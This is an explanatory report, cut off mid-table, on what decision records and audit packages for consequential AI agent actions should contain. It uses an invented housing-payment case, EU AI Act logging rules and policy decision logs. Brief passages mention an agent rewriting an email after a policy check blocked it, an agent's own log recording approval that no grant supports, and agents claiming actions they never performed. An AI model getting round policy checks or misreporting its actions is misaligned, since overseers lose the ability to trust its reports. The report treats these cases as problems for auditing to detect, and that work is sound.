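# Decision records for consequential AI actions: what an audit package should contain

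## What a decision record is, with an example

A decision record documents one decision or action. It covers what an organisation decided, what material it used, who or what made the decision, which rule applied, and what resulted. Such records are older than AI. Courts in the United States judge a public agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and software teams write short "architecture decision records" to explain why they chose a design. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes both practices. AI systems renew the question of what to record because software now takes steps that used to be taken by clerks, who could usually say afterwards what material they had in front of them.

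The *model* in these systems is usually a large language model, a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and that takes in and returns text. The *prompt* is the text it receives, normally standing instructions plus the material for the current case. An *agent* is software that uses a model's output to determine its next step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes agent systems as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems". An agent acts through a *tool call*, a structured request to another program such as a payment system or a mail server. A *policy bundle* is the versioned set of machine-readable rules in force when the system allowed or blocked the action.

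### What makes an action consequential

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a decision is consequential when it bears on someone's access to, or eligibility for, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. The definition excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing and, less obviously, fraud-prevention technologies. Software can fall under the bill without making the decision itself, as long as its output is a more than trivial factor and affects the outcome. The bill lists recommending, ranking and scoring among the ways this can happen. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

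The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits. The Act's *Recital 58* explains that this is because people who receive such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. Systems that make recommendations can also be high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a system that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and then makes a recommendation to a case handler. The page classes that system as high-risk, but not one that only picks which office should assess the application.

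Eligibility is too narrow a test for an organisation deciding what to record, though. It would miss an agent that emails a confidential document to a newspaper, because nobody has been refused anything. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) starts from what agents do outside the model, such as deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an early agent that worked through websites, singled out mistakes that are hard to reverse and described confirmation prompts before critical actions. Under a definition that combines the two, an action is consequential when it has a *side effect*, meaning a change outside the model, and that change either causes somebody a loss that matters or is hard to undo. The definition applies whether or not a person took the final step.

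### An invented case: the housing payment

In this invented case, a benefits agency suspends a housing payment when the claimant's monthly income exceeds 2,000 euros. One claimant sends in a payslip for 3,000 euros that covers two months. Her monthly income is 1,500 euros, so the payment should continue.

1. An intake agent reads the 3,000 euros as one month's income.
2. A rules agent, which a contractor runs, returns the limit of 2,000 euros.
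3. A decision agent compares the figures and recommends suspension from April.
4. A caseworker approves the recommendation.
5. A payment tool suspends the payment, and a letter tool informs the claimant.

The intake agent made the only mistake, in the step that looks least like a decision. The later steps were correct on the figures supplied, since 3,000 is more than 2,000. Both laws are clearly aimed at recommendations like the decision agent's. The intake agent, taken alone, looks more like the tools that the European Commission exempts, such as software that summarises medical reports for a case handler who must then review the relevant information. The exemption would probably not apply here, because the intake agent's figure feeds directly into the recommendation. But an agency that kept records only of its "decision-making AI" could easily leave out the intake step, where the mistake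 was made.

### What an ordinary log would hold

Suppose the agency keeps a plain prompt-and-response log, which records the time, the text sent and the text returned for every call to a model. For the decision agent, the log contains a prompt with an income of 3,000 euros and a limit of 2,000 euros, followed by a response recommending suspension from April. If the log also covers the intake agent, it contains the payslip's text (or perhaps only a file name) and a response giving the monthly income as 3,000 euros. The contractor's agent runs elsewhere, so any entry for it is in the contractor's log. The approval, the suspension and the letter are not calls to a model, so the log has no entries for them.

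The claimant wants to know why the payment stopped, which income figure the agency used, where that figure came from, and where to send a correction. The log contains the figure, but it doesn't link the figure to her payslip or include an address for complaints. She is the person least likely to see the log, though she would spot the mistake immediately if she saw "3,000 euros a month".

The caseworker's manager has different questions. Did the caseworker have the payslip on the screen, or only one line with an income and a limit? Did the approval come before the suspension? Did the caseworker change anything, or ask anyone? The trade publication TechTarget makes the same point about hiring software, where an ordinary audit trail can show that an approval happened, but the employer also needs to know what the reviewer "actually saw" and what they accepted, edited or escalated. The manager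 will also want to know how many other claimants send in two-month payslips, which is hard to work out from a log that doesn't link figures to documents.

An outside auditor would ask which model version and instructions produced the reading of the payslip, and whether 2,000 euros was the limit in force for April. The decision agent's prompt contains the limit, but only as the agent's copy of what the contractor returned. The auditor would also ask whether the payment system did what the decision agent recommended, and whether the log is complete, which reading the log can't establish.

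Some of the missing material probably exists somewhere. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators need the model version, prompt templates, generation settings and release approvals, which are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper doesn't estimate how common this is, but anyone who has tried to piece together an old software release will find it believable.

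### Log, trace, record and package

An *event log* is a time-ordered list of things a system did, which the system writes automatically. The prompt-and-response log and the payment system's log are both examples.

A *trace* links the steps of a single run and shows which step called which. The auditor could use it to see that the decision agent called the contractor's rules agent before making its recommendation. But Nian and colleagues note that "a trace records what each step did, but not what it relied on". The trace might show that the intake agent ran before the decision agent, but not that the 3,000 euros came from this payslip. They add that current traces seldom represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate phases. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the record contains only the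 email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy.

A *decision record* takes a single decision as its unit and gathers the information that bears on it. Brandes would reserve the term for "unsettled" claims, which can't be decided by inspecting the object or mechanically applying an agreed rule, and considers an event log enough for the rest. On a strict reading, the agency in the housing case needed only an event log, because the payslip would have settled the income and comparing it with the limit is mechanical. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since one of the three worked cases in *Record Sufficiency* applies a deterministic rule to changes in a clinical-trial registry and still gets a full record. For AI systems, it seems safer to let the consequences of an action trigger the record, rather than doubt about a claim, because the problem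 can be that nobody had any doubt.

An *audit package* is the decision record together with the items it cites, as the organisation hands them to an auditor: the payslip, the configurations, the approval, and confirmations from outside the agent. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed teaching case. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor receives three logs with three writers:

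- the agent's own log;
- the log of an authorization server, which issues permissions known as *grants*;
- the delivery log of the mail gateway.

For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment fingerprint, and the server's log shows that a person approved the grant beforehand. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, shows no grant. A reader with only the agent's log might well have thought both emails were approved.

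Other sources use different names for the same things. TechTarget uses "decision trail". *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "evidence record" for what the system produces once per decision. Ojewale and colleagues use "audit trail" for something much larger, which follows a model from its training data through release and monitoring. The housing suspension would be one small event near the end of that trail.

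### Accountability, auditability, auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people use loosely. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for a violation. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

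In the housing case, the agency determines how auditable it will be when it chooses which records to keep, before anything goes wrong. The audit comes after the complaint, and the auditor can work only with the records that survived. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which seems right, but auditability doesn't guarantee accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration whose definition Brandes quotes, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The agency could keep a flawless audit package on the suspension without having to answer to any such forum.

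### What a fuller record would contain

Recent proposals overlap a good deal. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives an example in which several agents confer before one takes a risky step. The session record preserves the proposed action, the policy version, the approval requirement and any dissenting views. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* adds the complete chain of delegation and links to the records of parent agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would connect the original request to the permissions, the data touched and the validation, and would give each reader a different view. The claimant would see the action that concerns her, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy, while the auditor would see policy and model versions, checkpoints and overrides.

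| Part of the record | In the housing case |
|---|---|
| Request and permissions | The task that started the run; what each agent had permission to do |
| Inputs | The payslip, with its amount and the period it covers |
| Model path | For each agent: provider, model and version, endpoint, any fallback, generation settings |
| Prompt version | An identifier for the exact instructions and template each agent received |
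| Policy bundle | The version of the income rule in force, with its limit of 2,000 euros |
| Upstream dependency graph | A map from the recommendation back to the intake agent's figure and the contractor's limit |
| Validation results | The outcome of any check before the suspension, such as one on the payslip's period |
| Approval | Who approved, when, which exact action, and what was on the screen |
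| Side effects | The suspension and the letter, with entries from the payment and mail systems |
| Reasons and challenge | The grounds for suspension; where and how the claimant can contest it |
| Origin and protection | Who wrote each entry, when, and what would expose a later change |

### Four views of what the record is for

One view is that the agency only has to log what it needs to demonstrate legal compliance. Ojewale and colleagues want a record that lets an organisation or an outside reviewer reconstruct what ran, what changed and who authorised it. Brandes wants the record to give reasons that a reader can understand and challenge using only the record and the items it cites. Zhao argues that records written only by the agent and the team running it can never confirm that all the agent's actions complied with a policy, so somebody else must hold a record too.

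An agency can act on all four at once. The claimant gets a page of reasons, the auditor gets a detailed trace under restricted access, and the payment system supplies its own entry for the suspension.

The conflicts are over how much to keep and who writes the record. Keeping the whole payslip and every prompt makes a decision easier to reconstruct, but a log fitted to a legal purpose can be much thinner, and data minimisation rules are another reason to keep less. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that tension but do not resolve it. A page of reasons short enough for the claimant to use will omit most of what an auditor needs to rerun the case. The agency also writes that page itself, so the page cannot serve as the independent evidence that Zhao requires. The drawback of a second record-keeper is that one more party holds data about the claimant. Zhao would limit that party's record to the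 fields needed to check the claim.

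## The view that a log fitted to a legal purpose is enough

This is the only one of the four views supported by a statute. The EU AI Act states what logs are for and, for nearly every high-risk use, lets the company that builds the system choose which fields to record. A benefits agency that took this view would check that its logs serve the purposes in the Act, keep them for as long as the Act requires, and treat any further record as optional.

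### The case for leaving the fields open

The Act's high-risk rules apply to software that marks exams, software that ranks job applicants, and AI inside lifts and medical devices. No single list of log fields suits all of these. A short list would omit information that matters for each system, and a long one would include irrelevant fields, such as a caseworker's name in the log for a lift. If the rule states a purpose instead, each provider can record what the risks of its own system call for, which is roughly what lawyers mean by proportionality.

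Field lists also go out of date as the technology changes, while a rule that names purposes can stay as it is. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and a list from that year would probably have described a classifier, with fields for an input, a score and a threshold. It would have had no field for a prompt version or for one agent's output becoming another agent's input. Agents are still hard to place in law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, and "Agentic AI" appears there only in a leftover category for emerging technologies.

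Stating the log's purposes also lets the provider leave out any field that doesn't help with any of them. Without stated purposes, the cautious choice is to keep everything, including records that nobody will read. Whoever investigates the housing payment then has to find one payslip figure among thousands of entries about memory use. Each extra field about a claimant is also personal data that someone has to protect.

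EU legislators moved further in this direction in 2026. The original Act required the Commission to impose a harmonised template for the plan under which providers monitor their systems after sale. The amending regulation removed its power to do so, partly to give providers "more flexibility" to adapt monitoring to their organisation. Instead, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

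The argument depends on someone correctly identifying which events must be logged for a given purpose. Under the Act, that is mostly the provider, who designs the logging before anyone has complained about a decision.

### What the Act requires

The *provider* develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. In the housing case, the agency is the deployer, and it would also be the provider if it had built the system itself.

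The central provision is short. In the European Commission's *Article 12*, an official copy of the text, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logging must capture events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
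- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

None of these mentions an individual decision. The article uses the word "traceability", but for how the system functions, to a level that suits its intended purpose.

Article 13 covers the instructions that the provider supplies with the system. Where relevant, they must describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. This is useful because a caseworker's manager may be unable to read a log full of internal codes. But Article 13 adds no events to the logs required under Article 12.

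The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers for the logs they control. Shortening this to "keep logs for six months" presents the minimum as the rule and omits the exception. For a benefits system, an appropriate period should last at least as long as a claimant can appeal, though the Act doesn't say so.

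The duty to keep logs covers only those under a party's own control, which is a problem in the housing case. The contractor runs the rules agent, so the agency may hold no log of it. If the contractor supplies only a component and isn't the provider of the whole system, Articles 19 and 26 may not require anyone to keep that log.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards and the national authorities weren't ready, and in the July amendment the European Union set two later dates:

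- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26, but it clarified how they apply to older systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers later copies of the same system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. So if the housing agency's system went live in the autumn of 2027 and nobody redesigned it, the agency could lawfully run it for almost three years without the logging that Article 12 requires.

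### What the draft standards add

The EU expects technical standards to fill in much of what Article 12 leaves open. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, supplies the technical specification, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and maps it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement.

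CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 from the European standards committee, starts by defining an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. The second part of the definition is valuable because most ordinary logs have no entry for something that didn't happen. If the housing system should have checked the period a payslip covers and the check never ran, the missing check would count as an event. The draft's own examples are more industrial, and include temperature readings, alarm states, processor load and bandwidth.

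Under the draft, the provider identifies *hazardous situations*, meaning circumstances that expose people to a source of harm, and then works out how much traceability the system needs. There is no universal list of events to log. Harm includes interference, including economic interference, with fundamental rights. If the harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it, which could be well over six months for a tenant who loses a home. Other clauses cover reassessing over time which events to log, and the events that serve each purpose in Article 12.

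ISO/IEC 24970 goes into more detail about what an entry contains. The best public account of its clauses is a second-hand summary of the 2025 draft in *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject. Under the draft, logging has three kinds of trigger: routine operation, automated checks and interventions by people. Entries record error codes and their severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalations, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. Retries and fallbacks are among the phases that Nian and colleagues found missing from current traces, so recording them would be an improvement.

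The standard also contains an *information model*, a description of what log entries hold and how they relate. According to VDE, this is a sample that providers can adapt, and the draft imposes no fixed schema. A provider that looks for a list of fields in the Act, then the European draft, then the international one therefore ends up with an example, which supporters of this view would consider a success.

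Smith notes that neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final on 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 was at enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The European catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply both standards before the duties start. The international edition of ISO/IEC 24970 may come earlier, since the project page for *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards institute, already labels it "ISO/IEC 24970:2026".

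The logging draft also relies on standards for quality management and risk management. The European committees adopted the quality-management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The risk-management standard, which was still a draft in May, matters more here because the provider's list of hazards determines what the log contains.

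### Rules that do name the fields

The AI Act specifies log fields for one kind of system, *remote biometric identification*, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. According to the European Commission copy of Article 12, the log must record when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

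A similar list would have helped the housing claimant. The log would hold the time of the run, the source of the 2,000-euro limit, the payslip that led to the suspension, and the caseworker's name. An auditor with those four items could probably find the mistake in minutes. This weakens the claim that fields have to stay open. Legislators can write a short list that works when they know in advance what kind of decision a system will support, and deciding who qualifies for a benefit is not much harder to understand than matching a face. The better defence of the open rule is that Annex III covers many kinds of decision, and writing a good list for each would take years.

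US securities law has taken the other course for decades. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-3 requires a broker to make a memorandum of each customer order, executed or not, showing its terms, the account, the times of receipt and entry, and the price if the order is executed. Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep the memorandum for three years. Electronic records must either be impossible to overwrite or have an audit trail from which the original can be re-created. The required fields do not refer to any technology, so they still applied when trading moved from paper tickets to algorithms. But they do not cover the reasons for an order. If an AI system had suggested the trade, the memorandum would show what the broker bought and when, but would have no field for the suggestion or the grounds for it.

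Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models. Under it, institutions are expected to keep an inventory of their models, with details such as each model's owner, version, approved uses and known limitations. The inventory describes models rather than individual decisions. After a refused loan, an auditor could use it to establish that the bank had approved this version for lending and knew its limitations. The auditor would need another source to find out what information the model received about the applicant.

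A benefits agency subject to all three approaches would have quite a good record: the model from the Canadian inventory, the transaction from the American memorandum, and the input and reviewer from the biometric list. No single regime requires all four. Each regulator specified what its own supervisors needed, which is how record requirements should be set under the purpose-based view.

### The housing payment under Article 12

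Even if the duties already apply and the agency takes them seriously, it could argue that any of several quite different logs serves the purposes in Article 12.

| Log | How it could serve Article 12 | What it would show about the housing payment |
|---|---|---|
| Operating log: run times, model versions, errors, processor load | Reveals failures and unplanned changes to the system | The run took place on the expected versions, with no errors |
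| Monitoring statistics: suspension rates, share of recommendations that caseworkers reject | Reveals a change in behaviour after launch | Nothing about any one claimant |
| Inputs and outputs of the decision agent | Lets the agency watch the recommendations | An income of 3,000 euros, with no sign of where it came from |
| Inputs and outputs of every agent | Serves all the purposes | The payslip text and the misreading, but not the suspension or the letter |

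Good engineering practice supports the last row. The aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, describes a log of each inference (each time a model produces an output) and its accompanying details as useful for every purpose in Article 12. A provider that followed the guide for the intake agent would record the mistake. But the Act doesn't clearly require that much logging, and nobody yet knows whether a regulator would accept only the operating log and the statistics.

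The draft European standard leaves the claimant worse off than the Act's wording does. For the purposes of Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. An account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the provider verify that the system ran as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The housing system meets both conditions, because the intake agent was the right version and its purpose is to read payslips. An inspector could confirm this from the log and close the file while the payment was still suspended.

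The error details in ISO/IEC 24970 would not help much either, because no operation failed or needed a retry. The intake agent returned a number in the right format on its first attempt.

A defender of Article 12 could reasonably reply that a system that misreads incomes presents a risk to fundamental rights, so the Act requires the log to record the events that would reveal the misreading. A provider that had listed "income read for the wrong period" as a hazard would record the period each payslip covers, and a reader of the log would see "3,000 euros, two months" next to a monthly income of 3,000 euros. This is probably the right reading of the article, but it still depends on the provider having thought of two-month payslips beforehand.

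If the provider didn't think of them, monitoring may catch the problem later. If enough claimants appeal, the agency notices that it keeps reversing suspensions, and the provider adds the missing field. That is a respectable result for a product regulation, because it fixes the fault for everyone who applies afterwards, but the logs for people whose payments stopped earlier still lack the field. How much that counts against the view depends on whether the record is meant to keep the system safe or to settle what happened to one person, and Article 12 is mostly about keeping the system safe.

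### How far other duties fill the gap

Supporters of the view can reply that the law does not rely on logs alone. Article 86 of the Act gives some affected people a right to an explanation, and administrative law in many countries obliges an agency to give reasons. But an official who writes the reasons has to take them from some record. If the agency has only the decision agent's log, it could write in good faith that the claimant earns 3,000 euros a month, which would meet the duty to state a ground but repeat the mistake.

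The 2026 amendment adjusted several of the supervisors' own powers. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body looking into the housing payments could use this power to get the agency's logs. But the power covers material created or maintained under the Act, so the body couldn't use it to obtain a payslip period that no system recorded.

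The Commission's AI Office can go further and order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. This would help if logs were about to reach the end of their six-month retention period. But the amended Act gives the AI Office this role only for systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines, with some exceptions. National authorities are responsible for a benefits system that a contractor has built on another company's model. The order also comes after suspicion has arisen, when the useful entries may already have been deleted or may never have been recorded.

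Article 25 could help with the contractor, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies tools or components for it to agree in writing on what information and technical access the third party will give. A well-drafted agreement would secure the rules agent's log, including the version of the limit it returned. But the agreement's stated aim is to let the provider comply with the Act, so if the Act doesn't require a record that explains one suspension, the contractor can fairly say that the agreement needn't cover such a record either.

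The most helpful duty in the housing case is probably the oldest one, which is that public agencies must keep case files. The payslip would be in the claimant's file whether or not any AI had read it. An auditor who compared the file with the decision agent's log would see that the payslip covered two months, while the log recorded a monthly income of 3,000 euros. This check works because the misread input was a document that came from outside. But the contractor's limit reached the decision agent as a message between two programs, and a case file would not contain that message unless somebody had decided beforehand to keep it.

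## The view that the record must let an auditor reconstruct the run

Supporters of reconstruction would make that decision in advance, for the contractor's message and everything else that shaped an output. Ojewale and colleagues argue that after a harm, the organisation often can't establish which version of its system was live, which data influenced it, who approved the release or why somebody changed it. They propose replacing scattered files and email threads with one chronological record of technical changes and the human decisions that authorised them.

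Reconstruction is a stricter test than the one in Article 12, because an auditor has to establish what the intake agent received and returned for one claimant. It is weaker than replay, because the auditor only has to read the records, not rerun the model.

### Recording the whole life of a system

Ojewale and colleagues start long before the decision. Their events cover five stages:

- In pretraining, the developer records where the training data came from, how it processed the data and trained the model, and who decided to release it.
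- When an organisation selects a model, it records the exact version, the licence and the person responsible.
- During adaptation, it records changes to the model or its prompts, the test results and the decision to release.
- At deployment, it records which approved version runs where, with which settings, and who may change it or roll it back.
- In operation, it records periodic checks, complaints and incidents, and what anyone did about them.

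A benefits agency would probably buy its model, so the developer would hold the records of pretraining events. Ojewale and colleagues accept such gaps because no single organisation controls the whole lifecycle.

Their architecture has three layers. *Emitters* are small pieces of code, attached to tools teams already use, that write a structured event when something happens, such as a new prompt template going live. People also add events for approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. The events go into an *append-only store*, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. An *auditor interface* filters the events by model, dataset or deployment, compares two releases, and exports the entries needed for an investigation. All events share a few core fields, including the time, actor and event type. A sector can add its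 own rules to that core, for instance that an approval must appear before a deployment completes.

The paper also comes with a small open-source library, written to show that the design is feasible. For each live request, the library stores a *hash* (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the request and another of the response, along with the response time and an optional preview. An auditor who already had the exact request could use the hash to confirm that it was the one sent, but could not read "3,000 euros" from the hash. The design allows for pointers to fuller logs under tighter access, and an auditor would need those logs to reconstruct the housing decision.

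In one of their scenarios, a hospital group uses an assistant to draft visit summaries and follow-up plans. A committee approves a limited rollout on the understanding that clinicians will review and edit every draft. Months later, the safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups for patients with abnormal test results, and in many of these cases the clinician had used the assistant. The audit trail would show reviewers which version was active at each visit, when somebody changed the prompts, and whether the safeguards for mandatory sections were on, though they would still have to read the patients' charts. Ojewale and colleagues say the reviewers also need to know how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. But the events they list would show only whether the hospital required clinicians to edit drafts, not whether clinicians did so.

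The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper leaves the study of how auditors work with such trails to future research. Nian and colleagues make the more specific criticism that the trail follows the life of a model rather than the run of an agent. It has events for the start of fine-tuning and the completion of a deployment, but none for tool calls, retries or handovers between agents. This criticism seems mostly fair, although Ojewale and colleagues do ask for links from outputs to the decisions they influence, without specifying what those links contain.

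In the housing case, the auditor would learn from the trail which configuration the agency had deployed in the week of the run. If the agency was testing a new prompt on a tenth of its claimants at the time, the auditor would also have to work out which group this claimant was in. It is easier to write the configuration into the record of each decision.

### The fields of one decision

The *model path* records which model read the payslip, and with what settings. If the usual model was unavailable and the request fell back to a smaller one, the agency may never have tested the model that made the mistake. The name "intake agent" isn't enough to identify the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a display name such as "coder" can refer to different model versions, sessions or sets of permissions, and proposes linking each role to a particular instance, configuration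 and parent run. Whether a provider's version name can be trusted, and whether the model would give the same answer twice, are separate problems.

The *prompt version* identifies the instructions the model had. A template name is not enough if anyone can edit the template in place. Suppose the agency's "payslip-intake" template includes the line "If the payslip covers several months, divide the amount." Somebody deletes the line on 10 March, the run takes place on 12 March, and a colleague restores the line on 20 March. An auditor who opens the template in May finds the line there and would reasonably blame the model for ignoring an instruction it never received.

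The agency can avoid this with an identifier computed from the template's text, or with version numbers that nobody can reuse, as long as it also keeps the old texts. Ojewale and colleagues would track prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies the same way, so that each change can be traced to a person and a time.

The *fully assembled prompt* is the template after the software has filled in the payslip and any other case material. It shows what the model received. Software often cuts long documents to fit, and if it cut the part containing the pay period, the template would look fine and the problem would be visible only in the assembled prompt. But the assembled prompt doesn't show who deleted a line from the template, or when, so the auditor needs both.

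Keeping this much is feasible, at least in a laboratory. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which a fixed snapshot of a small model made about 180,000 high-level decisions. For each decision, the researchers kept the complete prompt, the raw responses, the parsed result, the action after the simulator applied its limits, and the reason for any fallback. But they had no real claimants' data to protect, and they controlled the model.

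*Retrieved documents* are passages that the software looks up and adds to the prompt. They show an auditor what else the model had to go on. If the agency has guidance on two-month payslips but the search returned a page about pensions, the fault lies in the search. The record needs the version of the document and the passage used, because a link to a guidance page, like a template name, doesn't show what the text said at the time of the run.

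*Tool definitions* describe to the model what each tool does and what information it takes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway that stores a hash of each tool's description when somebody approves the tool, which makes later changes detectable. A stored definition shows what the model was told about the tool, but it may not describe the tool accurately. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that descriptions may leave out capabilities or side effects.

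The auditor therefore needs the arguments and result of each tool call as well, and even the result can mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a command that reports an error after changing part of its environment. If the payment tool stopped the housing payment and then timed out, a log containing only "error" would suggest that the payment had continued.

The *raw output* is the text exactly as the model returned it, before any software interpreted it. An auditor can use it to check whether the model made the decision at all. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) tested whether agents repeat their decisions. When the test software couldn't find a permitted decision in the model's text, it filled in the last label on the task's list, which was "investigate" for compliance tasks and "quarantine" for data tasks. The stored records don't distinguish these defaults from real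 answers, so the paper could report only that the recorded decisions agreed. If the housing system's default were "suspend", an unreadable response would be recorded as a recommendation to suspend.

These fields are much less useful in separate, unconnected logs. The software library described in auditable's *Architecture* creates one record per decision, containing the data the agent read, the model that produced the output and the action the agent took, so an auditor doesn't have to match them by time.

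### Which rule was in force

The outside auditor in the housing case also wanted to know whether 2,000 euros was the limit in force for April. Suppose the contractor keeps the rule in Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that evaluates machine-readable rules for other software. According to OPA's *Bundles*, OPA receives the rules in a bundle, an archive of policy files and data that can include a *revision*, a string identifying that edition. OPA periodically checks for new bundles and enforces them without a restart. Two servers can therefore apply different editions for a while, so the date the contractor published a bundle doesn't establish which edition a server applied to a particular request.

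OPA solves this by writing the revision into the log of each decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists the fields of an entry, among them:

- a unique decision ID;
- the bundles that contained the policy, with the revision of each at the time of evaluation;
- the rule that the caller queried;
- the input and the result;
- the time.

In the housing case, the entry would contain the query for the April limit, the answer of 2,000 euros and the bundle revision that produced it. When logging is on, OPA returns the decision ID to the program that sent the query, so the agency can copy the ID into its own decision record. The auditor can then ask the contractor for that entry, retrieve that revision of the bundle and read the rule.

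This works only if the revision is reliable. The bundle's publisher chooses the string, and OPA's documentation describes the file that holds it as optional. A contractor who published a corrected bundle under the old string would recreate the problem of the template edited in place. The documentation's example uses a Git commit hash, which avoids this because Git computes the hash from the content. Digital signatures can also help. The revision doesn't cover data that the contractor loads into OPA outside the bundle, so the bundle should include the 2,000 euro figure.

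The decision log can also have gaps, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody queried the rule. An operator can write rules that drop some decisions from the log, and OPA discards entries that exceed a rate limit the operator has set.

OPA handles deliberate omissions better. If the operator removes a claimant's name before the log leaves the server, the entry lists the name field as erased. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for this distinction between evidence withheld under a policy and evidence the system never captured. An auditor who can tell the two apart knows which missing fields are worth requesting.

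### What a validation result is worth

"Validation passed" can refer to at least four different checks, and a record that contains only those two words is close to useless.

A *schema check* tests whether an output has the right form. *Governed MCP* (2026) begins its series of checks with one that compares each tool call with the format the tool declares. Models now pass such checks almost every time. In the insurance simulation, the first response had a valid form at all but 11 of 262,563 decision points. The intake agent's 3,000 would also pass.

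A *policy check* tests a proposed action against rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places this check in front of every tool. Besides allowing or blocking an action, the check can send a lawful but consequential one to a person for review. The system records every decision, so an auditor can also see the attempts it stopped.

A rule may be simple arithmetic even when the facts it uses come from a model. In the housing case, checking that 3,000 is more than 2,000 needs no model, but the 3,000 came from one. A record that presented the comparison as a deterministic check would be accurate but misleading. *ActGov* (2026) includes a useful catalogue of the facts its policies use, with a column that marks whether a language model helped establish each one.

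A *model-graded check* uses another model to judge the output, and the faults it can catch depend on the material it is given. A grader given the payslip might notice the two months, while one given only the recommendation and the two figures would find everything consistent. *MemComposer* (2026) includes a prompt for re-examining customer-service runs that had already passed their test. The grader is told to look for false statements to the customer, wrong calculations, forbidden changes the agent attempted, and actions it claimed but never performed. The list is a good guide to what a pass on the final result can hide, though it doesn't establish how common these faults are.

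A *pre-release evaluation* tests the system on a set of cases before it goes live. Ojewale and colleagues would have the record state which data the testers used and what limitations they knew about when they signed off. If every payslip in the agency's test set covered one month, a 99% score would be no evidence about this claimant's payslip.

| Check | What to store with the result | What a pass leaves open |
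|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Schema version, raw output, any retry or automatic repair | Whether the value is correct |
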